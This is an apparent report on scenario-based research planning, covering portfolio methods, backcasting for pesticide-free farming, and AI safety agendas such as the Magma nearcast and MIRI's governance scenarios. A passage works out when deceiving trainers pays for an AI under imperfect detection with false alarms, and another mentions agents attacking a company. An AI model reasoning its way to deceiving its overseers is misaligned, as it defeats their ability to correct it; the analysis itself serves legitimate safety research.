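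The group focused on the 26 candidate portfolios that contained eight actions. The portfolio with the lowest maximum regret also had the best worst case. It combined four actions that did fairly well in every scenario, such as investing in the platform, with four that did very well in one, such as working with partners. This resembles the mix of broad and specialised programmes in the worked example, though here it resulted from the companies' own ratings. The managers didn't want to make large, irreversible investments in actions that would pay off only in some futures. They could start the core actions immediately and put small initial sums into the borderline ones, then expand or abandon those later.

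The method needs a result for every action in every scenario, the cost of each action and a few statements about probability. The results are the weak point. In the steel case they were averages of people's ratings, and an error in a rating carries through to the list of core actions, however carefully the method treats the probabilities. *Robust Portfolio Modeling for Scenarios-Based Project Appraisal*, a 2005 outline by Liesiö, Mild and Salo, also accepts imprecise results, but wider ranges leave more portfolios to choose from. The costs in the steel case were rough too. The actions were described only as short themes, so the planners assumed that all 23 would cost about the same.

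The recommendations also hold only if exactly one of the listed scenarios comes true. Vilkkumaa and colleagues state this condition, but it is hard to meet over fifteen years.

In *Supporting Scenario‐Based Decision‐Making With Multi‐Objective Optimization*, Korhonen, Liesiö and colleagues (2025) do without probabilities. They treat the result in each scenario as a separate goal and reject an option only if another does at least as well in every scenario. This avoids arguments about probability, but it may not narrow the choice at all. Each of the four programmes in the worked example is best in some scenario, so all four would remain, and the funder would have to decide how much each scenario matters.

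There is little evidence that these methods lead to better decisions. *A framework for selecting action portfolios with incomplete and action-dependent scenario probabilities* (2025) reports on a newer version that the payments unit of the Nordic bank Nordea used for its strategy. In later interviews, participants said that the unit had acted on recommendations, that they had information that helped them judge the recommendations as events unfolded, and that the level of strategic discussion had risen. This is encouraging, but the interviews can't show what the bank would have done without the method.

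### When research changes the odds

Every calculation so far assumes that the funder can't affect the probabilities. That is reasonable for a city that studies typhoons, since its research won't change how many form. But a funder that works on safe designs for AI might make developers more willing to adopt them, and so make some scenarios more likely.

Vilkkumaa and colleagues allow for this by giving each group of portfolios its own scenario probabilities. The steel companies thought that seven of their 23 actions could noticeably change these probabilities. For example, they agreed that work on information security and on European steel legislation would make the unattractive scenario "Stuck in tar" less likely relative to "Fast transition".

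Accounting for the actions' effect on the odds of each scenario changed the recommendations. "Sector-focused development" suited "Stuck in tar", and it was borderline for portfolios of nine to eleven actions when the planners ignored this effect. When they included it, the action became exterior, because the rest of the portfolio made "Stuck in tar" less likely. Three actions suited to "Fast transition" went from borderline to core in portfolios of ten to fifteen actions. A research funder can make the same mistake by paying one team to prevent a future and another to prepare for it, without asking whether the first team's success would make the second team's work unnecessary.

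When research can change the odds, the funder also has to judge how good each scenario would be. With fixed probabilities it could ignore this, because its choice of programme didn't affect which scenario came about. Suppose a fifth programme develops ways to check whether countries are respecting an international halt to AI development. Its value is 8 in D and zero in the other scenarios. At a 15% chance of D, its expected value is 1.2, the lowest of the five.

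But governments may be more willing to agree to a halt if they can check that others are complying. Suppose the programme raises the probability of D from 15% to 25% and lowers that of A from 35% to 25%. Its expected result in D rises to 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the funder also thinks that D is 40 points better than A, apart from any research, the shift is worth another 0.10 × 40, or 4. The total is 6, compared with 5 for programme 4. To match programme 4, the programme has to raise the probability of the halt by about eight percentage points. For someone who thinks a halt would be worse than A, perhaps because it would delay medical advances, the shift is a loss.

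The steel companies' calculation added up the effects of the chosen actions in each scenario but gave no separate value to the scenario itself. It therefore favoured futures in which the actions would bring benefits, whether or not those futures were otherwise better for the companies. That may be a tolerable approximation for a business, since its actions usually bring benefits when it does well, but it can be badly wrong for research that protects people. Embankment research is most useful when storms are terrible, so a calculation that counted only the research results would treat it as a benefit if the city made storms worse.

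The estimates also become harder. The participants need a separate set of probabilities for each group of portfolios that affects the odds differently, and they have to judge how much their own work would change the world, which invites wishful thinking. The steel companies avoided estimating every figure by agreeing on four general statements, such as which of two scenarios an action would make more likely. Their influence was at least believable, because they would be among the first to build such a platform.

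A small research funder can rarely change the probability of an international agreement by eight percentage points, and it deserves even less credit if a dozen others are working toward the same agreement. It should therefore first choose its programmes as if the odds were fixed. If a programme would be worthwhile only because it might change the odds, the funder should ask who would have to act differently and why this research would persuade them.

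## Working backward from the scenario to projects

A funder that has chosen as its design basis a future in which Europe farms without pesticides still has to work out which projects follow from it, including what a plant biologist should do next year.

### From an end state to a first project

Suppose a wine region wants to stop using fungicides by 2050. Its planner could proceed as follows.

1. She fixes the end state and the date. Many organic growers spray copper, which kills fungi but builds up in the soil, so she has to decide whether copper counts. She excludes it, and adds that the region must still produce about as much wine as now.
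2. She lists what has to be true or available in 2050. The vines resist most diseases, growers know when an infection is coming, something other than a fungicide controls the mildew that remains, and people buy wine made from unfamiliar grapes.
3. She sorts the needs. Resistant vines already exist, and cheap disease sensors are an engineering problem. In her region no known microbe suppresses the remaining mildew reliably, so finding one takes research. Getting people to buy the wine takes marketing and perhaps a change in labelling law, and she shouldn't pay scientists to do either.
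4. She orders the research by what depends on what and how long each step takes.
5. She counts back from 2050 to find what must start now.
6. She gives each project an owner and a test it can fail, such as "by 2029, sensors that cost under €50 detect nine out of ten infections".

The fourth and fifth steps are mostly arithmetic. The durations here are invented.

| Step | Years | What must come first |
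|---|---|---|
| Develop cheap sensors | 3 | Nothing |
| Record infections over enough seasons to predict them | 7 | Sensors |
| Find a microbe that suppresses mildew | 6 | Nothing |
| Test the microbe in vineyards | 4 | Microbe and predictions |
| Get it approved and produce it | 5 | Tests |
| Persuade growers to adopt it | 5 | Approved product |

Growers have to apply the microbe just before an infection, so the region can't test it properly until someone can predict infections. The chain that begins with the sensors takes 3 + 7 + 4 + 5 + 5, or 24 years, and must start in 2026. The chain that begins with the search for the microbe takes 20 years, so it could wait until 2030. A committee that chose by scientific interest would probably fund the microbe first and miss the deadline because work on the sensors started too late.

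Replanting also takes time. If growers replace 5% of their vines a year, they need 20 years and must begin by 2030 to finish by 2050. Breeding a better variety takes perhaps another 15 years, so to have a new variety throughout the region by 2050, breeding should have started in 2015. The region therefore has to use the resistant vines it already has or accept a later date.

A plan like this has no slack, and research can also fail outright. The chances of success multiply, as they do for the assumptions in a detailed scenario, so a plan that needs four independent results, each with a 70% chance, has only a 24% chance of getting them all. The planner can improve those odds by funding alternatives where the plan has only one route. For example, two independent searches for a microbe, each with a 50% chance of success, give a 75% chance that at least one succeeds.

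### Relevance trees and backcasting

Military and industrial planners developed similar procedures in the 1960s. In *Technological Forecasting in Perspective* (1967), a report for the OECD, Erich Jantsch distinguished *exploratory forecasting*, which starts from present knowledge and projects where it may lead, from *normative forecasting*, which starts from future goals and works back to the technology they require. One tool he described was the *relevance tree*, which the American company Honeywell had used in a system called PATTERN to decide which military and space technologies deserved research.

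Planners build a relevance tree by dividing a goal into the things it requires, and dividing those again until the branches are small enough to be projects. In a simple version, experts give each branch a share of the importance of the branch above it. The wine region's experts might give 0.6 to preventing infections, 0.3 to stopping infections that have begun and 0.1 to selling damaged grapes. Within prevention, they might give 0.5 to resistant vines, 0.3 to predicting infections and 0.2 to planting hedges. The relevance of prediction to the whole goal is 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18.

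These products let a committee compare hundreds of proposals from different fields. They can also mislead the committee, because they count each branch separately. Predictions are worth more than 0.18, because the microbe, on another branch, is of little use without them. A relevance tree also has no dates, so the planner still needs the table of steps.

John Robinson introduced the word "backcasting" in *Energy backcasting* (1982). He was more concerned with how a society could reach an energy future it wanted, and whether that future was physically feasible, than with which future was likely. In *Futures under glass* (1990) he set out six steps. The analyst determines the objectives, turns them into goals and constraints, describes the present system, specifies the outside factors, builds the scenario and examines its impacts. If the impacts conflict with the goals, the analyst goes back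 and changes the scenario. This check matters for research funders because a future can meet its main target and still do harm elsewhere.

In *Essence of backcasting* (1996), Karl Dreborg argued that backcasting is most useful for complex problems that need major change, especially when current trends are part of the problem, markets neglect the harm, and the horizon is long enough to leave real choices. A forecast built on those trends is unlikely to suggest a way out of them. In his view, backcasting helps people discover options, so a backcast shouldn't be judged by whether its future comes true. This is a good reason to study a desirable future, but a weaker reason to spend a whole research budget on one, because the money is lost if nobody changes the trends.

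### Why aim for zero pesticides

Pesticides fit Dreborg's conditions well. In 2008 the French government started the Ecophyto plan to halve pesticide use within ten years, but use rose instead (*Cultiver et protéger autrement*, 2019). That document is the French National Research Agency's call for projects under a new €30 million programme, known in English as "Growing and Protecting Crops Differently". The programme was meant to make farming without pesticides possible between 2030 and 2040. INRAE, then called INRA, led the science.

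The programme's founders chose when to begin by counting backward. According to *Cultiver et protéger autrement* (Jacquet, Huyghe and colleagues, 2019), research takes about 10 to 15 years to change what farmers do, so research for the 2030s had to start around 2020. Some farmers had already cut their pesticide use by 20 to 30% with existing knowledge. Other policies were supposed to spread those results, while the new programme was to prepare the next stage.

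Its supporters argue that a target of zero pesticide use changes the research questions. Most farmers spray on a schedule or when they see a pest, and because the products work however severe the attack is, farmers have little reason to keep pests scarce. A researcher who wants to reduce spraying can look for smaller doses, better timing or more accurate machines, and can assume that farmers will still spray in an emergency. If farmers can't spray at all, she has to find out how to stop pests from building up, through crop rotation, resistant varieties, soil microbes or the layout of the landscape. She also has to study these methods in combination, because a single substitute rarely controls pests as well as a pesticide.

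INRA had bred four grapevine varieties that resist the two main mildews, and Jacquet and colleagues report that growers who plant such vines can cut fungicide treatments by 80 to 90%. Halving pesticide use would therefore mostly require persuading growers to plant them, while eliminating it would also require research into how to avoid the remaining 10 to 20% of treatments.

A target of 90% would raise nearly all the same questions, though, since few farmers could reach it just by spraying more accurately. It would also leave them some treatments for emergencies, and the last few treatments may be the most expensive to replace. Zero seems to work better as a way to select research than as a policy. A funder can use it to exclude projects that only refine the sprayer, even if the funder doesn't believe governments should ban every product.

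ANR defines "zero" pesticides as no synthetic pesticides and no natural ones that significantly harm health or the environment. This rules out copper, which organic growers can use. Farmers could still spread protective microbes or release insects that eat pests.

### Three scenarios for 2050

INRAE also ran a foresight study for the programme, from about 2021 to March 2023. Mora, Berne and colleagues (2023), in *Foresight*, follow Robinson in starting from a "desirable future". The study's 144 experts included scientists, farmers, companies, campaign groups and local officials. They wrote hypotheses about food chains, farm structures, equipment and cropping systems, and combined them into three scenarios by morphological analysis. The team then simulated the scenarios' effects with a model of land use and trade, and worked back to the present for Europe as a whole and for four regions.

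| | Global market | Healthy microbiomes | Embedded landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop protection | Sensors and robots strengthen each plant's immunity | Farmers manage the microbes in soil and on plants | Varied crops, with natural habitats on 20% of the land |
| Diet | Current trends continue | Healthier, with less animal food | Healthier, with even less animal food |
| Trade in calories | Exports fall sharply | Europe becomes a net exporter | Europe becomes a net exporter |
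| Farm greenhouse gases, compared with 2010 | −8% | −20% | −37% |

The trade and emissions figures assume the lower of two sets of crop yields. With the higher yields, emissions in *Global market* rise by 9%. Across both sets, Europe's production in calories changes by between −5% and +12% from 2010. This range only partly addresses the fear that Europe would go hungry, because the team assumed the yields and the model can't test whether farmers would achieve them.

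Changes in diet also account for much of the benefit. Europe was a net importer of calories in 2010 but becomes an exporter in two scenarios because people eat less meat, which cuts the use of animal feed by 24% in *Healthy microbiomes* and by 43% in *Embedded landscapes*. Most of the fall in emissions also comes from livestock. If Europeans changed their diet but kept using pesticides, Europe would presumably still get much of the improvement in both calorie trade and emissions.

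For the regional work, 15 to 20 local people met in each of four places: Tuscany for durum wheat, south-east Romania for vegetables, southern Finland for cereals and oilseeds, and Bergerac-Duras in France for wine. The Tuscan group worked backward from the *Global market* scenario. On their path, food companies set pesticide-free standards and compensate farmers for some of the risk, farmers join large cooperatives, and a national plan funds research on breeding and digital tools. Robots eventually tend individual plants. Some milestones are easy to check, such as meeting half of fertiliser needs from organic sources or, in Finland, reaching a 60% organic share in food services.

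The paths to all three scenarios share several requirements, including trade deals that hold imports to the same standards, food labels, contracts that share farmers' risks, and rules that end in a ban. Mora and colleagues call these the robust elements of a transition. Governments and companies would have to put most of them in place, and a research funder could achieve everything in its own plan without any of them happening.

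### Which projects came from the scenarios

Two months later, the conference slides *European Chemical Pesticide-Free Agriculture in 2050* (Mora, Le Mouël and colleagues, 2023) listed what scientists know and what they still need to find out about the crop protection used in each scenario.

- For *Global market*, they know many of the molecular mechanisms behind plant immunity. They need measurable signs of it, maps of the genes that resist the main pests, and a better idea of how the methods for strengthening it interact.
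- For *Healthy microbiomes*, they can detect microbes and measure their genetic diversity. They need to learn which communities matter for which crops, what those communities do and how farmers can change them.
- For *Embedded landscapes*, they know the principles of diversifying crops. They need models that predict how much hedges and mixed crops reduce pests, as well as solutions for perennial crops.

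The programme had chosen its projects before INRAE presented the scenarios, although the list looks like the result of working backward from them. INRAE's *Kick-off meeting for the “Growing and Protecting Crops Differently” priority research programme* (2020) names ten six-year projects and dates their launch to September 2020, two and a half years before the scenarios were presented. Jacquet and colleagues had planned in 2019 to base the scenarios partly on the funded projects' assumptions and expected results, and ANR required the winning teams to help write the scenarios. Researchers from the projects also judged which knowledge was missing.

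The goal of zero pesticides shaped the ten projects. ANR distinguished its call from earlier ones that sought gradual reductions. It offered up to €3 million for large projects and required each of them to combine at least two of five themes, such as plant resistance and the microbes around plants. The scenarios for 2050 came too late to influence the selection and at most served to explain afterwards where the projects might lead.

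The projects' titles closely match the forms of crop protection in the three scenarios. CAP ZERO PHYTO applies "ecological immunity" to two plant families, DEEP IMPACT studies plants and their microbes, and BE-CREATIVE designs pesticide-free farming for whole territories. This match is not evidence that the projects were well chosen, because the teams supplied some of the hypotheses and had presumably read much of the same science as the foresight experts.

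The scenarios could still have influenced later projects, since they depend on new diets, trade rules and ways to preserve food with few additives, none of which appears in the ten project titles. INRAE's *European Chemical Pesticide-Free Agriculture in 2050* (2023) expresses the hope that the study will help scientists identify new lines of research, and Jacquet and colleagues had foreseen several waves of funding. But in a December 2025 presentation, INRAE (2025) still described ten projects and €30 million. Funders elsewhere may have used the scenarios. Within the programme, the scenarios were probably more useful for showing how the projects' results could fit into a working food system than for deriving the projects.

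### A desirable end state that may not arrive

INRAE chose a future without pesticides because people want it. Its experts combined hypotheses into scenarios using criteria that included consistency, plausibility and contrast, but they didn't rank the scenarios by probability. In 2023 INRAE acknowledged that European policies were struggling to make progress towards halving pesticide use by 2030.

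Politics has since moved the other way, at least according to the campaign Semaine sans pesticides (2026). It warns that a proposed European law would keep nearly 50 active substances with documented harms on the market indefinitely without reassessment. It also notes that over two million people signed a petition in 2025 against a French law meant partly to bring back a banned insecticide. Campaigners have an interest in sounding the alarm, and the petition shows that many people still want fewer pesticides. Still, it would be hard to call a pesticide-free Europe the most probable future.

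The technical prospects look better. INRAE's *Cultiver sans pesticides c'est possible* (2026) reports on a ten-year trial of nine cropping systems and concludes that farming without pesticides is possible. Farmers would need more varied rotations, buyers for the extra crops, better prices, and public policies that support these changes. The trial must have begun before the programme existed, so its results can't be credited to the programme.

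A funder that works back from a desirable future should therefore ask how useful each project would be if that future were only partly achieved. Resistant vines are useful even if growers keep using some fungicides. Research on storing food without preservatives may be much less useful if Europeans still eat as they do now.

### The Dutch programme for 2040

In 1993 five Dutch ministries started the Sustainable Technology Development programme, which worked back from people's needs in 2040. Its planners assumed that the population would double and average wealth would grow fivefold, while total damage to the environment had to fall by half. Each unit of wealth would then have to cause a twentieth as much damage (2 × 5 × 2 = 20), an improvement of about 6.6% every year for 47 years. Like the French target of zero, this target was meant to rule out small adjustments to existing products.

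The teams began with needs such as food, water and transport. A team that starts from the need for protein, rather than from pig farming, can consider peas as well as cleaner pig farms. The food team, which brought together companies, researchers and officials, worked on "novel protein foods" that could replace part of the meat people ate. A later research programme, PROFETAS, compared pork with pea-based foods on environmental, technical and social grounds.

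Jaco Quist, Wil Thissen and Philip Vergragt followed up three Dutch backcasting exercises in *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (2011). Two of them, on protein foods and on combining several uses of farmland, came from the programme. About ten years later, both had led to further research and to activity in business and government, while the third had led to little. Even the two successes remained niches and hadn't displaced ordinary farming or meat. Quist and colleagues stress how much depended on an inspiring vision and on people who kept promoting it after the workshops ended.

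This is modest evidence in favour of working backward. Three cases without a comparison group can't show what would have happened anyway, and Vergragt had helped run the programme. Companies in other countries developed meat substitutes without such an exercise. The finding about committed people is more useful, because a funder can act on it by giving each project an owner who will still be there in five years.

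### How the derivation goes wrong

A planner can describe 2050 well but miss what has to happen in 2035. In *A research agenda for scaling up agroecology in European countries*, Gascuel-Odoux, Lescourret and colleagues (2022) describe the redesign of farming as a long process of adaptation whose path nobody can define in advance, and add that farms may become more vulnerable for a time. A grower who stops spraying this year may lose the harvest before enough useful insects have moved into the new hedges. A planner who looks only at the end state has no reason to fund research on the years in between. The planner should therefore describe at least one halfway point and ask whether a farmer could make a living at that stage.

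Many derived needs are also too vague to fund. "Determine how to modulate soil microorganisms" covers thousands of projects, and almost any result would count as progress. If the need is instead "Find a soil treatment that halves root rot in peas, in three regions and over three seasons", applicants know what to attempt and reviewers know what to check. If nobody can make a need this specific, a small exploratory grant may be necessary before anyone designs a large project.

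Planners can easily present existing work as if they had derived it from the scenario. Almost any study of plants has some connection to farming in 2050, and an institute that needs money for salaries has a reason to emphasise it. A funder can ask each team what it would do differently if the target were a 50% cut instead of zero. A team that would change nothing may still deserve support, but for reasons other than the scenario. The planner can also list the current projects that the scenario makes less important. If there are none, the planner probably started from the projects.

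Finally, planners could not have foreseen some of the most useful discoveries. In the early 1990s, a planner working back from disease-resistant crops would hardly have funded research on repeated stretches of DNA in salt-loving microbes. Such research helped reveal CRISPR, a microbial defence against viruses that scientists later turned into a tool for editing genes, including those of crops.

### Keeping part of the budget unassigned

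The CRISPR example is a reason to leave part of the budget free of the scenario. A funder can award open grants for good ideas whether or not they fit the scenario, which helps with discoveries that nobody can list in advance. It can also hold back a reserve until it has learned more, then use the money to pay for needs that the planner missed at first.

The French programme could have used a reserve. If it had held back €6 million, a fifth of its budget, until the scenarios were ready in 2023, it could have paid for two more projects of the largest size. Suppose each euro of that money would have produced 1 unit of value in 2020 but only 0.8 in 2023, because the results come later. Suppose also that there is a probability *q* that the scenarios reveal a neglected need worth 2 units per euro. Waiting is better if

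2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) > 1

which holds when *q* is more than one in six. For a study that involves 144 experts and covers the whole food system, that doesn't seem much to ask. If the planner thinks that the study will only confirm what the funded teams already believe, she should spend the money at once.

The case for open grants depends on who else pays for research. The ERC already supports scientists without regard to any scenario, so another €3 million of open grants in plant biology may add little. In a small field with a single large funder, nobody else will support an idea that doesn't fit that funder's plan. Public institutes may also be better placed than companies to take such risks. Jean-Noël Aubertot, who initiated the ten-year trial, argues in INRAE's leaflet that it is important for public research to take risks to explore what is possible.

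Open grants need separate reviewers, because reviewers who spend most of their time on the scenario will tend to favour applicants who mention it. A reserve of unassigned money attracts lobbying from teams that have overspent, so the funder should decide at the outset who controls it, when they must spend it, and which existing project gets the money if nothing better turns up.

Little evidence exists on how large the unassigned share should be. Between a tenth and a fifth seems reasonable for a funder whose scenario is decades away and whose field has other sources of money. The share should be larger if the planner had trouble rewriting the needs as projects that could fail, because she then knows less about the route than her timetable implies.

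## How AI safety agendas choose the future they plan for

AI safety researchers can't count back from a date set by their own programme, as France's pesticide researchers could, because AI companies largely decide how fast the technology advances and the main forecasts of human-level AI are about two decades apart. Researchers also disagree about who will build such AI, by what method and under how much government control. Every agenda in the field assumes some answer to these questions, but the reasons for those answers are quite different.

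### Nearcasting and the company Magma

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, explained why it was hard to decide what to fund. Many actions that would help if AI developed in one way would do harm if it developed in another. Helping a careful company move faster, for example, is good if the main danger is a reckless rival but bad if the main danger is the race itself. Nobody could settle such questions for a technology that might be decades away, so Karnofsky proposed *nearcasting*, which means planning for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) as if it arrived in a world much like today's. He took the name from nowcasting, in which forecasters estimate, say, who would win an election if it were held today.

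His nearcast concerns Magma, a fictional AI company that his colleague Ajeya Cotra had used in an analysis of how AI might take over. He assumed the following:

- Magma's leaders have good reason to think that they can build transformative AI within about a year.
- Magma trains its AI through human feedback on many kinds of task. Put crudely, people give a thumbs up or a thumbs down to what the AI has done, and it learns to do what earns approval.
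- Magma can deploy a system 6 to 24 months later than necessary, for the sake of safety, without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one in the meantime.
- Little else has changed since 2022. AI has many new commercial uses, but it can't yet do science unaided, and researchers still can't say much about what goes on inside a model.

Karnofsky liked this scenario partly because it is easy to picture one company facing one large decision in a familiar world. It is harder to reason about a company deciding, for the twentieth time in a year, whether to release a slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous model. Also, if transformative AI arrives soon, few people will have prepared for it, so early work could make more difference than in a future with decades to get ready. This argument doesn't require an early arrival to be likely. Planners can also repeat the exercise every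 few years and see how their conclusions change, which gives them a little feedback in a field where they otherwise get almost none.

He thought the real transition to transformative AI would probably be slower than in his scenario, where the transition has to be extremely fast because the world has barely changed and transformative AI is only a year away. He also expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight. He thought planners should separate the themes that would hold in many futures from the details that wouldn't, much as someone can predict that the world will warm over the coming decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day.

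Kokotajlo (2020), in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, warned that people tend to imagine AGI in a world like the present, although almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed in important ways by then. He therefore listed many possible changes, such as much better persuasion tools, a shortage of computing hardware or a collapse in people's ability to discuss problems sensibly. He and Asya Bergal also made a button that generates random futures from probabilities the user enters. It treats the changes as independent, so some of the futures make little sense, but he still found it useful. The futures it generated from his own probabilities struck him as too crazy, so he concluded that those probabilities were too high.

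One entry on Kokotajlo's list was software that completes code the way a phone completes text messages, which he thought could multiply programmers' productivity. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Someone nearcasting in 2020 could easily have left out AI-written code, and with it the chance that AI would do much of the work on AI safety. A nearcaster can check her conclusions against such a list by asking which would still hold after each change.

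Research that follows from Magma's position has to apply to the kind of AI companies already know how to build. It includes giving models more accurate feedback, testing them in situations that were not in their training, studying their internal workings, and using limited AI systems to check more capable ones. If transformative AI comes from a different method, much of the feedback work would be wasted, though some of the tests would still apply.

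Magma also needs the months of delay. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks that summer, after its agents attacked another company. The pause doesn't show how long OpenAI could have waited, but a plan that needs six months of delay should also have a version that can be carried out in two weeks.

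### Putting numbers on Magma's prospects

Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann extended the nearcast later in 2022 and each estimated how Magma would fare. They also gave ranges for where they thought their estimates might end up after a few months of full-time work on the question.

| | Lifland | Siegmann |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI | 25% (10–50%) | 56% (42–78%) |
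| Share of that chance lost if half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared | 3% (0.5–10%) | 0.4% (0.1–2%) |

By Lifland's estimates, losing half the field would lower the chance of success by 3% of 25%, or about 0.75 percentage points. By Siegmann's, it would lower it by 0.4% of 56%, or about 0.2 points. Both figures are small because, as Lifland explained, success depends mostly on how hard the problem turns out to be, which nobody controls. They may still justify a lot of work, because 0.2 points is equivalent to about 16 million lives if the catastrophe would kill everyone. But all these figures apply only if the Magma scenario occurs, so a funder has to multiply them by its probability before comparing them with other uses of the money.

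Lifland's and Siegmann's estimates differed partly because they made different assumptions about what kind of AI Magma would need. Lifland was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an AI that fully shares human values, while Siegmann assumed, for simplicity, that one that does what its developers intend would be enough. A funder could pay for work on this disagreement, since it affects the estimate more than most technical details do.

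Lifland also divided his 25% among the ways Magma might succeed. He gave 10 points to theoretical insights that nobody has had yet, and 5 each to a basic theory of how intelligent agents work, a makeshift combination of training methods that turns out to suffice, and finding an AI's goals inside the model and changing them. A planner can derive projects from the last three but not from an insight nobody has had, so by his figures working backward doesn't help with two-fifths of the 25%.

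The exercise also exposed a technical disagreement that a vaguer discussion might have missed. Karnofsky had suggested that even a small increase in the odds of catching a deceptive AI could greatly reduce what it gains by deceiving, especially if trainers punish hidden misbehaviour heavily. Lifland and Siegmann replied that the trainers would also need to avoid false alarms. Suppose an AI earns 1 for honest work and 2 for deception that nobody notices, and loses *L* whenever the trainers judge it deceptive. If they catch 5% of deceptions and never accuse an honest AI, deception is worth

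0.95 × 2 − 0.05*L*

which falls below 1 once *L* exceeds 18. If they also mistake 5% of honest work for deception, honest and deceptive work carry the same risk of punishment, and no penalty makes honesty the better choice. Researchers who develop a deception detector should therefore measure how often it accuses honest models as well as how often it catches dishonest ones. Even a perfect detector helps only if the AI cares about the reward.

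### A plan for AGI within three years

In December 2024 Nikola Jurkovic published a plan for people who, like him, expected AGI in about three years. He defined AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, and his median date was 2027. The plan covers two periods. In 2025 and 2026, people still do most of the research at AI companies. From 2027, AI agents do most of it, and by the end of 2028 people can no longer contribute to the technical work.

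He concluded that the main purpose of safety research before 2027 is to let people hand the work over to AI agents safely. Researchers need ways to control those agents, to tell whether they are secretly working against their developers, and to convince others to stop if nobody can show that the agents are safe. Companies need a written plan for what the agents will study and a commitment on how much computing power will go to safety, because devoting 25% could lead to a very different result from devoting 0.1%. They also need security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

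Jurkovic advised individuals to drop anything that AGI could do later and to skip preparatory steps. For example, someone who plans to spend a year at an ordinary software firm to qualify for a job at an AI company should apply to the AI company now. Jurkovic also advised researchers outside the AI companies to multiply a project's importance by the chance that a company will use the results. One way to estimate that chance is to ask whether the company's staff would share the results in the office chat.

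Several of his dated assumptions can now be checked. He expected scores of around 85% by June 2025 on SWE-bench, a test in which AI fixes real software problems. Anthropic's best models scored about 73% that May, or about 80% when they could pick from several attempts, so he was somewhat early. He also expected AI assistants to manage most two-hour software tasks by the end of 2025. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 320 minutes. METR later found that its method overstated recent results by up to 20%, but the assumption still holds by a wide margin on its tests.

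Jurkovic assumed that at the end of 2026 agents would do programming tasks lasting several days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days, although METR's tests can't reliably measure anything longer. Tidy test problems are easier than work in a real company, and Jurkovic warned that benchmark results are weak evidence of practical effects.

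Jurkovic's political assumption looks worse than his technical forecasts, which have held up fairly well. He expected the American government to take control of the AI companies in late 2026, to a degree bordering on nationalisation. Instead, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that September, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Jurkovic's advice to keep a clean record for a security clearance depends on the political assumption, as does his view that outside researchers will soon have almost no influence. His advice on handing research over to AI depends on the technical forecasts, so a reader can keep that advice and drop the parts of the plan that depend on a government takeover.

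Jurkovic's median date of 2027 also leaves an even chance that AGI comes later, perhaps much later. If everyone followed his advice and AGI came in 2040, the field would have too few people with long training and little research of the kind that takes fifteen years. He acknowledged that there are good bets on a later arrival but wanted people to discount them. This is reasonable advice for one person choosing a job, but a large funder needs to keep some of the slower work going.

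### Four scenarios and a preferred one

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked mainly on technical AI safety before turning to policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written by two members of MIRI's technical governance team, lists about 400 research questions under four scenarios for how countries respond to advanced AI.

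In *Off Switch and Halt*, governments build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere, and then agree to stop it, possibly for decades. In *US National Project*, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide. In *Light-Touch*, companies develop AI with little regulation, much as they do now. In *Threat of Sabotage*, countries keep one another's AI weak by threatening to damage any project that gets too far ahead. The table gives one question for each scenario and Barnett and Scher's ratings of four risks. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent.

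| Scenario | A question it raises | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | How can governments check that known computing centres aren't violating a halt? | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | How could the project recognise that its strategy is too dangerous? | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | How can companies protect their models and methods from theft? | High | High | Medium | Medium |
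| Threat of Sabotage | How could countries sabotage one another's projects, and would that lead to escalation? | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher give most attention to the halt because they consider it the most credible way to avoid human extinction. They don't claim it is the most probable scenario, and they say the political will for it doesn't exist now. They chose it because they want it, as INRAE chose a Europe without pesticides. They think the other three scenarios are reckless but study them because the world may well end up in one. For those scenarios, they mainly ask how to make a bad situation somewhat safer and how to move from it to a halt.

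Working backward from a halt gives the agenda a clear order. Before governments can agree to stop, they need a way to check that others have stopped, which requires knowing where the specialised chips are and what people are using them for. Before that, someone has to find out how many chips a dangerous project requires, and whether the number is falling. Barnett and Scher ask governments only to build the off switch now and to decide later whether to use it. The programme therefore depends less on the preferred future, since a government that rejects a halt may still want to be able to shut down a terrorist's AI project.

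The ratings are less helpful for choosing between the scenarios, because they come from people who already favour a halt and the "low" risk presumably applies to a halt that works. If one country secretly continued developing AI, the risk of losing control of it could be as high as in a national project, and the countries that complied would have fallen behind. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of implementing a halt among its drawbacks, but a planner comparing scenarios should also rate the version in which the agreement fails.

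If governments never want a halt, research on the details of enforcing one would be mostly useless. But tracking how much computing power frontier AI needs is relevant to all four scenarios, and work on stopping the spread of dangerous models would help a national project as well as a halt. A funder who doubts that a halt will happen could start with questions that matter in more than one scenario.

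Barnett and Scher expect reality to mix their scenarios, and one mixture, in which a country slows down alone, has since attracted interest. In October 2026 Forethought, an AI strategy research group, argued that the United States has room to slow its frontier AI because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. A country that slows down alone has no treaty to enforce, but it needs to know how large its lead is. The MIRI agenda already lists measuring that lead as a priority question, though under the national project.

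### Comparing strategies across many scenarios

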